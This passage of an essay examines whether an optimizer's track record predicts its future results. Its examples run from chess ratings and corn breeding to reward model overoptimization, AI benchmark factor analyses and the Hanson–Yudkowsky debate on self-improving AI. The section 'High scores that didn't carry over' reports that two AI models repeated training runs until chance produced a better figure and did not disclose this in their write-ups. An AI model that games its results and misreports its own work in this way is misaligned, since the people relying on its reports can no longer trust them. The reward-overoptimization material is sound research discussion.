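A much larger study found very little gain. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, added a correction to Elo based on whether a player's moves are better or worse than usual for that rating. They started with about 10 million online games and kept players with at least 100 of them. On average, the corrected ratings reached new levels only 0.28 of a game earlier than plain Elo. The correlation between the correction and a player's change in rating over the next few games was about 0.03, which accounts for roughly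 a thousandth of the variation. Zhou and colleagues call this significant by a standard borrowed from finance, where a tiny advantage can be valuable over thousands of trades, but it would barely help someone forecast a chess game.

These players had long, recent records, so their results already showed how strong they were. Looking at their moves ought to improve forecasts more when results are few or old.

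### When the results are out of date

The pandemic stopped most official chess in April 2020, so ratings froze while children kept improving at home. Regan, who checks tournaments for cheating, needed to estimate their current strength, because a child who plays far above an outdated rating looks like a cheat. *Pandemic Lag* (2021) describes how he adjusted the ratings. For each month since April 2020, he added 15 points to a young player's rating, or 25 if the player was born in 2008 or later. He added less for players who were already strong.

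At the 2021 US junior women's championship, the players' official ratings averaged 2101, their adjusted ratings averaged 2300, and the quality of their moves corresponded to a rating of 2337. In the other junior championship, the three figures were 2492, 2550 and 2527. With only ten players in each event, the averages could easily be off by 80 points, but larger tournaments gave similar results. For 108 players at a 2023 event in Astana, the adjusted ratings averaged 2341 and the moves corresponded to 2347. For 98 players in Biel, the figures were 2408 and 2383.

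The size of the adjustment matters a great deal for some players. In July 2023 an Indian player, Velpula Sarayu, was beating masters in Spain with an official rating of 1845. Regan's formula put her at 2398. Against an opponent rated 2300, her expected score would be 0.07 by the official rating and 0.64 by his. (He also had a version that allowed for slower average gains among teenage girls. It gives her 2224, and an expected score of 0.39.)

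A forecaster who knew a player's age and why ratings had stopped being updated could do much better than one who had only the rating. Regan checked his forecasts against his own measurements of move quality rather than separate game results, but a gap of 200 points is too large for that to explain. His knowledge also came from records, those of other young players, whose moves at online championships in late 2020 were better than their frozen ratings implied. Ruth could have used that knowledge without referring to optimization.

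A player's moves can also show that a good record comes from cheating. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes how FIDE, the international chess federation, uses Regan's model to detect it. If the model gives a player a 50% chance of choosing the computer's top-ranked move in each of 300 positions, the expected number of matches is 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A player with 185 matches is four standard deviations above that, which is about the threshold for flagging a player. If that player is using a hidden phone, the record of wins is accurate, but the wins will stop when an arbiter finds the phone, and Ruth could not have foreseen that from the record alone.

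### The best of *n*

In all these cases, somebody had to estimate a player's strength from past play. The results of a simpler kind of optimization can be forecast before it has any record. If the black box draws *n* designs at random and keeps the best, and the quality of random designs follows a known bell curve, then *n* determines how good the winner will be on average.

The middle column of this table gives the winner's expected lead over the average design, in standard deviations. The other columns give this lead for two curves with the same average and standard deviation but different tails.

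| Number of designs | Flat, with a fixed maximum | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 155 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a design twice as good is only eight times as rare, no matter how good the designs already are. On a bell curve, very good designs become rare much faster.

With four designs, the three curves give nearly the same answer. Someone who had watched the box pick the best of four a few dozen times would have little idea which curve applied. If the box then drew a million designs, a forecast of 4.9 could be nearly three times too high or thirty times too low. *n* is a good measure of how hard the box is searching, but forecasting from it also requires knowing the shape of the tail.

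Converting *n* into bits adds another difficulty, because there are several ways to do it. For the best of 16:

- The number of candidates is 2⁴, which gives 4 bits.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the winner's distribution from the original one is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in natural units, or 2.65 bits. Measured in the opposite direction, it is 17.6 bits.
- Yudkowsky's formula gives 4.9 bits on average. The winner's baseline chance is the smallest of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of minus its natural logarithm is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16.

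All of these describe the same search. If Sam hears only that the box applies "4 bits of optimization" to a bell curve, he should expect a lead of 1.8 standard deviations if the speaker counted candidates, about 2.2 if the speaker used the divergence that comes to 2.65 bits for this search, and about 1.5 if the speaker used Yudkowsky's formula.

### A hundred generations of corn

Plant and animal breeders also forecast the results of selection in advance, but they can't simply look up the best of *n*, because the offspring of an outstanding parent are usually less outstanding. They use the *breeder's equation*:

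response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation. The response is how far their offspring are above that same average. Heritability in this equation is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. If the chosen cows give 1,000 pounds more milk than average and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should give 300 pounds more.

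One of the longest tests began at the University of Illinois in 1896, when Cyril Hopkins analysed 163 ears of corn. Their oil content averaged 4.7% and ranged from just under 4% to about 6%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Each year he and his successors planted seed from the oiliest ears. After 100 generations, the corn contained about 22% oil.

On a bell curve with Hopkins's figures, the best of a million ears would have had only about 6.7%. The best-of-*n* forecast fails because it assumes the breeder keeps drawing from the same distribution. Crossing the chosen plants brings together gene variants that were scattered among different ears, so the whole distribution moves up before the next selection.

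Keeping the top fifth of a bell curve gives a selection differential of 1.4 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the breeder's equation predicts a response of 0.17 points a generation, or 17 points in 100 generations, which matches the observed change. The agreement is partly luck, because the heritability was chosen to illustrate the calculation and the equation doesn't guarantee that heritability or variation will last for 100 generations.

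The Illinois breeders also selected a second strain for low oil. If its oil content had fallen at the same rate, it would have reached zero after 28 generations. Instead it fell to about 1% or lower and could hardly fall any further. Selection was equally persistent in both directions, so a forecaster who knew how strongly the breeders were selecting would have expected equal changes, unless they also knew that oil content can't fall below zero.

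Breeders also have to estimate heritability, usually by comparing relatives in their records, much as dairy farmers estimate how well one lactation predicts the next. Breeders use the theory of inheritance to decide which comparison to make and how to use the result.

### Selecting on an imperfect score

AI developers often have a language model write several answers to the same request and keep the one that scores highest. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second AI system trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so the highest-scoring answer may not be the best one.

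The breeder's equation is again the simplest account of the difference. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. When quality and noise vary equally, that share is half. The best-scoring of 16 answers then has an expected true lead of 1.25 standard deviations, instead of the 1.8 it would have without noise. The equation also implies that expected quality always rises with the score.

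Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it doesn't. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. As they selected harder on a small model's score, the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. For the best of *n* answers, it followed the curve

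gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in natural units, and α and β depend on the small reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain is 0.99 for the best of 16 answers. It peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and is back down to 1.16 with 60,000.

They proposed this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Its predictions were accurate, so in this case a formula based on the amount of optimization did forecast results beyond the observed range. But they had fitted the formula to earlier results, and they needed a different one for reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write higher-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning also produced far more divergence than selection did for the same improvement. They concluded that divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much optimization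 different methods apply.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Work from 2026 has done more to explain where such curves come from.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They assumed that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the data contain *M* comparisons between answers, and the divergence is at most *K*, they proved that the gain can't exceed

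σ · √(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. For the best of 16, the part of the limit that depends on *K* is 1.9 standard deviations, not far above the 1.8 that a perfect score would achieve.

The formula separates how hard a process searches from how much information it has about its target, which "optimization power" combines. The smaller of the two limits the gain. Past a certain point, searching harder adds nothing unless the process also gets more data, and the gain grows very slowly as data increase. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons (*M*), the best gain rose roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which increases by only 40% when *M* goes from 600 to 300,000. The fit was close, although a plain logarithm did almost as well in some tests.

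Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, considered questions with right and wrong answers. Selection succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few answers to choose from, the averages matter most and selection helps. With many, the winner comes from the far end of one of the two curves, and the wider curve reaches further. If both are bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

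*n** = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Scores for right answers average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers average 0. The table compares two possible spreads for the wrong answers' scores.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Correct with 2 answers | Correct with 100 answers | *n** |
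|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 62% | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 61% | 45% | about 7 |

(The formula for *n** is only a rough guide. With exact averages for the best of each group, the wrong answers catch up at nearly 40,000 and a little over 50.)

Success rates from choosing between two answers would barely distinguish these cases, and would give no reason to expect that choosing among a hundred would help in one and do harm in the other. The answers' scores contain the missing information. Yano and colleagues propose fitting two bell curves to the scores, assuming that the curve with the higher average belongs to the right answers, and stopping before wrong answers dominate the selection.

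Knowledge of this kind, meaning a stated distribution or a mechanism that someone can check, improves a forecast on a familiar task. The label "strong optimizer" is a good substitute for that knowledge in the first row, where choosing from more answers gives better results, but a bad one in the second row. Ruth can work out from the scores which row applies, but Sam can't tell from the label.

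## Do strong results on some tasks predict results on new ones?

Chess games and best-of-*n* selection are familiar tasks, repeated many times. Employers have to make a harder forecast, because many applicants have never done the job they want. Psychologists have compared applicants' test results with their later job performance for about a century, so hiring provides the longest record of forecasts from one kind of task to another. Similar research on AI systems is only a few years old.

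### Mental tests and job performance

People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or mentally rotating shapes. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a common factor, which he called *g*. Tests of *general mental ability* estimate *g* by combining scores on several kinds of question. The estimate is itself a short track record on tasks that hardly any job includes.

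Malcolm Ree, James Earles and Mark Teachout (1994), in *Predicting Job Performance*, asked whether specific abilities improve on it. They studied about a thousand US Air Force recruits in seven jobs, who had all taken the same ten-part entrance test. The researchers split the ten scores into one general component and several smaller ones, which captured whether someone was better at, say, technical questions than verbal ones. They then compared these with how well the recruits carried out samples of their actual work. The general component had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with performance, after statistical corrections. Adding the smaller components raised this by only about 0.02 on average. (The method credits the general component with everything the tests share, including technical knowledge that several of them cover.)

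*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, 1998) pooled 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. General mental ability ranked near the top for predicting job performance, just behind *work samples*, in which applicants do part of the job. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2022) lowered most of these validity estimates.

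| Method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 | Revised figure, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The revision concerns a correction for *range restriction*. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' did, and the correlation among employees understates how useful the test was for hiring. A correlation of 0.25 among employees becomes 0.36 after correction if applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out, but only 0.27 if they were 1.1 times as spread out. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had applied a large correction to many studies that needed little or none, because those studies had tested existing employees who had not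 been hired based on the test.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction in such studies can be substantial, so the new figures may be too low. But Sackett and other colleagues found a corrected correlation of just 0.22 for general mental ability when they looked only at studies from this century.

These differences matter less for a single forecast than readers of the debate might expect. For two employees picked at random, the one with the higher ability score should be the better worker about 67% of the time if the correlation is 0.51, 60% if it is 0.31, and 57% if it is 0.22. All three are better than chance, but none would justify much confidence about one person. The correlation also varies with the kind of job. Schmidt and Hunter gave 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs but only 0.23 for completely unskilled ones, both with the older correction.

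Their figures can also be used for something close to the two-forecaster test. Suppose Ruth knows only how an applicant did on a work sample, while Sam also knows the applicant's general ability score. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that adding the score raises the correlation with job performance from 0.54 to 0.63. With the 2022 figures, the correlation would rise from 0.33 to 0.39 if the two measures overlap as much as Schmidt and Hunter assumed. So results on unrelated puzzles do improve a forecast based on the job's own tasks, and Ruth's forecast would improve just as much if she saw those results.

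### One factor in AI benchmark scores

Developers compare AI systems on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Researchers can treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then look for a common factor in the scores.

Studies that look for a general factor in language models' test scores nearly always find a large one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that it explained 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a share of 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used 19 models and five benchmarks and found a share of 90%.

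These percentages overstate how much the tests have in common, because the first factor would have a 20% share even if five tests were unrelated. A share of 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 between the five benchmarks, which is still far higher than in most studies of people or birds. At that level, the one-factor formula gives a model's record on four benchmarks nearly all the weight in a forecast for the fifth.

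That assumes the fifth benchmark resembles the first four. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests whether models can write short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which asks hard questions on many academic subjects. MMLU-Pro wasn't among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. Despite the common factor, HumanEval scores would have been almost no help in predicting MMLU-Pro scores.

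Other analyses find that one factor isn't quite enough. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. That sample had only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and comprehension correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in its data, but it used three for its forecasts. In some cases, two factors or more than three worked better.

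When all the benchmarks depend on the common factor to a similar degree, the factor analysis adds almost nothing to a forecast based on a model's average score. It is more useful when models have been tested on different benchmarks.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, partly because developers stop using a benchmark once every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

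score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A simple average can mislead because it ignores benchmark difficulty. Suppose model A has scored 90% on a benchmark of difficulty 1, and model B has scored 40% on one of difficulty 2.5, with α equal to 3 throughout. A has a much higher average, but its capability under the formula is 1.73, compared with 2.36 for B. On a new benchmark of difficulty 2, A should therefore score about 31% and B about 75%.

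Ho and colleagues fitted their scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They report accuracy as *R²*, the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means worse than that. The average R² was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But they had used those same scores in estimating the capabilities and difficulties, so this R² measures how well one number summarizes existing results, not how well it predicts new ones.

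A better test used a different kind of measurement, the *time horizon* estimated by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a known time horizon to estimate how it rises with capability on the common scale, then predicted the time horizons of the remaining models with an R² of 0.85. Predictions from GPQA Diamond alone, a benchmark of hard science questions, reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Two well-known benchmarks gave negative values. A few did better than the common scale, but on 13 models at most.

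A general score predicted results on another kind of task better than most narrow records did. But the test was fairly easy, because Ho and colleagues chose the remaining models at random and they came from the same period as the others. Forecasts of later models were less accurate. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's best models, probably because developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering.

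Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models. One weighted combination of the scores explained about 80% of the variation, and three explained nearly all of it. Ruan and colleagues used these combinations to predict how well models would do as agents, on tasks that require a series of actions instead of one answer. The predictions were accurate even for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models.

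### Forecasts for single questions

A capability score can predict that a model will get 70% on a benchmark, but not which questions it will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast success on individual questions from what each question demands.

The method uses 18 scales, covering demands such as quantitative reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. An AI model rates every question on each scale, from 0 to 5 in the version that *Scales++* (2025) describes. The tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. A separate program learns to predict success from the ratings.

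Suppose two models each answered 70% of past questions correctly. One can handle quantitative reasoning up to level 4 but social questions only up to level 2, and the other has the opposite profile. A forecaster who knows only their averages will give both a 70% chance on a hard quantitative question, but their profiles suggest that the first will probably get it right and the second probably won't. *General Scales* reports high accuracy in predicting whether models will succeed on unseen questions, including ones from new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, put that accuracy at about 88% for GPT-4o and a large Llama model. The improvement is smaller than this figure suggests, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right is correct 80% of the time.

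This method improves forecasts by adding information about the new task. Kumar wanted people to ask which variant of chess two players would be playing, and the ratings of demands provide the same sort of information. They also give Ruth a way to choose a reference class. She can ask which abilities a car requires and how the box did on earlier machines that required them, instead of deciding whether a car belongs with aeroplanes.

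### High scores that didn't carry over

Other researchers have tested whether the leading models' high scores carry over to new tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI model. Epoch AI compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to analysing the results.

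GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignored how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement (Epoch's full report puts it at 2%). Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better figure, and neither properly reported this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during their own training did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was a problem as well as finding one.

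This was one task, and the human standard was demanding because Epoch AI chose a published method that had worked, while most ideas that researchers try don't lead to a paper. A forecaster would need to know how often capable human researchers succeed with the same computing time to judge whether the models did worse than expected from their general scores.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

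All the models scored between about 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score in that range too, so a score under 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model's judgement is worse than guessing. But if general capability carried over to this task as it does between benchmarks, several of these models should have scored well above 60%.

The test has weaknesses. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals with a colleague. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that people were confident about after a discussion, and only pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything. One of the researchers replied that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of people who have talked. Another reader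 calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

At least part of the failure came from the models dwelling on how well each proposal answered its question, which their instructions, like the human judges', told them not to do. Opus 4.6 had written every proposal in reply to a question, and in 18 of the 92 pairs both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 was right on about 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If its overall figure of 60% comes from the same runs, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. Answering exactly what the prompt asks helps on most benchmarks, but that habit apparently hurt the models here.

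### A different result for research taste

Another test that uses the word "taste" had the opposite outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight unpublished problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. The test measured how much compute a model needed to match the best human expert's result. The expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

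The two results are compatible, since Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the TASTE study and the tasks differ. In TasteVal, the model sees the result of each experiment and can adjust its approach. In TASTE, it has to predict other people's opinions from a text and gets no feedback on whether it was right. Developers train models largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a skill that depends on such feedback might not extend to judgements made without it. Epoch AI's invention task counts against that explanation, because the models could measure their progress there too. But that task also required them to choose the idea and write all the code themselves.

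A model can do each part of a long task well and still fail at the whole. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes only 35% of projects. A forecast based on the separate parts would be too optimistic, as with the language models' block towers. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) found a similar gap in science. GPT-5.5 set new highs in coding and data analysis, but good results on the separate skills didn't reliably lead to good results on research from start to finish.

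Results on office work were similar. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method to newer data.

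A common factor predicts that models with high scores on earlier tasks will do better on a new task than models with low scores, but all of them could still fail it. Predicting their actual scores requires knowing how hard the new task is, which their earlier results don't show.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

A task's difficulty is especially hard to judge when every model fails it. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but according to R&D World, the best score among leading models at the benchmark's release was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6. A forecast of good results based on those models' scores on other benchmarks would have been badly wrong.

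General scores soon proved relevant to such games after all. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With different software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

An S-shaped curve can produce a jump like this from steady progress. Suppose a benchmark has an α of 10, so scores rise steeply once models are good enough. A model 0.5 units below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.7%, and one 0.05 units above it scores 62%. The two models are 0.55 units apart, which is how much Ho and colleagues found the best models had been gaining each year. Nobody could have predicted the jump from the early scores, because a model scores near zero whether it is just short of the steep part of the curve or far below it.

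Scores also depend on the software around the model, which is a separate difficulty. The same model scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another.

### What the correlations come from

Whether a new task will fit the pattern depends on why the old ones did. Models may have something like a general ability that each benchmark draws on. But separate skills would also correlate if they all improved for a shared reason. Among children between five and fifteen, for example, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Large, recent AI models likewise tend to beat small, old ones at almost everything. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, size explained only 25% of the variance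 in the general factor, so it can't be the whole explanation there.

For many forecasts this distinction makes no difference. If the next model is larger and larger models do better on the new task, the forecast will succeed even if there is no general ability. It will fail when a developer improves only one skill. Ho and colleagues found signs of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that requires recognizing places from pictures. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second component in benchmark scores, which he called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

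Developers may also train models for the benchmarks themselves, which Hong and colleagues compare to schools preparing pupils for an exam. This would raise scores on all the popular benchmarks together without improving anything else. Tests that developers have little reason to prepare for are therefore useful evidence. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) compared models on eight tests in Danish, and one component still explained 75% of the variation. Exam preparation does not easily explain that result, though the eight tests might have skill at Danish in common.

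The benchmarks are also alike, since most set short, self-contained problems that a computer can mark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both tests of knowledge, overlap even after accounting for the general factor. Ho and colleagues point out that their method would count a benchmark twice if someone split it in two. Their success with time horizons is the best evidence that the similarity of the tests doesn't explain everything, because METR's tasks include hours of software work. But the results of those tasks are still easy to check, unlike the proposals in TASTE.

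Much of the evidence for a common factor also comes from comparing models of very different strength, while people usually want to choose among the best few. The ten leading models in Ho and colleagues' study were within about 0.2 units of one another, on a scale where Claude 2.0 scored 1.40 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. This is the same range restriction that troubled the psychologists. If general scores and a new task correlate at 0.8 across all models, they correlate at only about 0.4 in a group whose general scores are a third as spread out. A company deciding between the top two models would learn more from trying both on a sample of its own work than from comparing their general scores.

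## Forecasts with no record to go on: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky has mostly used the idea of optimization to make forecasts about machines that can't be tested because they don't exist yet. He and Robin Hanson argued about those forecasts in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, their in-person debate from 2011, and a long report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

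Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local rise in AI ability, in which one system would become far more intelligent than anything else around in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was more than 10%.

If the two figures were exactly 1% and 10%, Yudkowsky would finish 3.3 bits ahead under the logarithmic score if the event happened, and Hanson would finish 0.14 bits ahead if it didn't. The outcome might not be known for decades, and if the event didn't happen, as both men thought more likely, their scores would barely differ. They spent much of the debate discussing how to make such a forecast.

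### Optimization that improves itself

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguishes whatever does the optimizing from what it produces. Natural selection produced cats, but cats didn't change how natural selection works. Likewise, human brains produced science, but scientists still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He allows for a few exceptions, including sex, which changed natural selection by recombining genes, and writing and science, which changed how people think. He writes that everything went faster after each of these.

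An AI system that could rewrite its own code would have no part that stayed fixed. Yudkowsky imagined a graph relating the optimization power going into a process to the quality of what comes out, then imagined feeding the output back in. If the system is too weak to improve itself, nothing happens, just as nothing would happen if someone told a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. Above some threshold, each improvement makes the next one easier to find. He called this reasoning by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. The concept of optimization power let him put natural selection, brains and AI on one graph, but he had no measurements for either axis.

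Hanson reasoned from four earlier occasions when growth became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Their timing suggested to him that another was likely within a century, after which the economy would double every week to every month. He gave a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2 that the series would not continue roughly as before, so a break would surprise him by only one or two bits.

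Such growth would be extremely fast, but Hanson didn't expect one small project to capture it. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked text in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, which Hanson considered an ideal chance for a small team to get far ahead. In the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse with a self-improving AI system "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart's tools had done too little to help people build better ones.

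Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's account against the past. If changes to the optimizing process matter most, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, and perhaps two of them fitted. Humans, farming and industry had brought jumps of similar size, but Yudkowsky's account seemed to imply that the jump with humans should have been by far the largest of the three. Hanson also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

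Yudkowsky answered that it had never occurred to him to derive such predictions. He was interested in how fast new designs appear, and population or output may be a bad measure of that. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy. It would replace the old kind, but the same supply of rabbits would then feed fewer wolves.

The wolves are a good reason not to judge Yudkowsky's theory by growth rates, but he had no other series of measurements to offer. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky could connect his abstractions to some data, because otherwise he couldn't see where the confidence came from. Ruth would have the same complaint about Sam if he forecast from a quantity that nobody had observed.

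### Which abstractions to trust

Yudkowsky defended his approach in *The Weak Inside View* by sorting forecasts by what the forecaster knows. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch because they understand every part precisely. For a task like many earlier ones, such as finishing a project on time, people do better to look at how long similar projects took than to imagine each step. For something really new, he thought both methods fail, because people just argue about which past cases are similar. The forecaster can only think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the arguments are lopsided, such as "Things should speed up here," without giving a figure for the new doubling time.

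His example was the steady improvement in computer chips, which depended on human engineers. If minds running a million times faster replaced the engineers, he expected progress to speed up, and said he would be indignant if it slowed down. He didn't claim to know by how much it would speed up. The forecast is sensible, but it relies on engineers' speed affecting how fast chips improve, and doesn't require a general concept of optimization.

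Hanson objected to the contrast between deep causes and surface trends. He wrote that every forecast ignores some details, and that which details are useful depends on the purpose. For example, we need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to judge how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to judge whether it would look good on a wall. He preferred the abstractions that economists use to study growth, because thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had mostly devised his own.

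*Test Near, Apply Far* turns this preference into a rule. Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test them on questions that are settled soon. *Vet Abstractions* suggests several tests, such as looking for examples that an abstract claim should fit, or checking whether two related abstractions give the same answer about the same case. Hanson writes that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people don't test their abstractions in these ways. He thinks educated people trust abstractions too much, because their peers admire them for using abstractions and seldom for noticing when one has stopped working.

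Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might have had too little evidence to handle it well. His rule may therefore leave a forecaster without an adequate tested abstraction, but that doesn't justify trusting an untested one.

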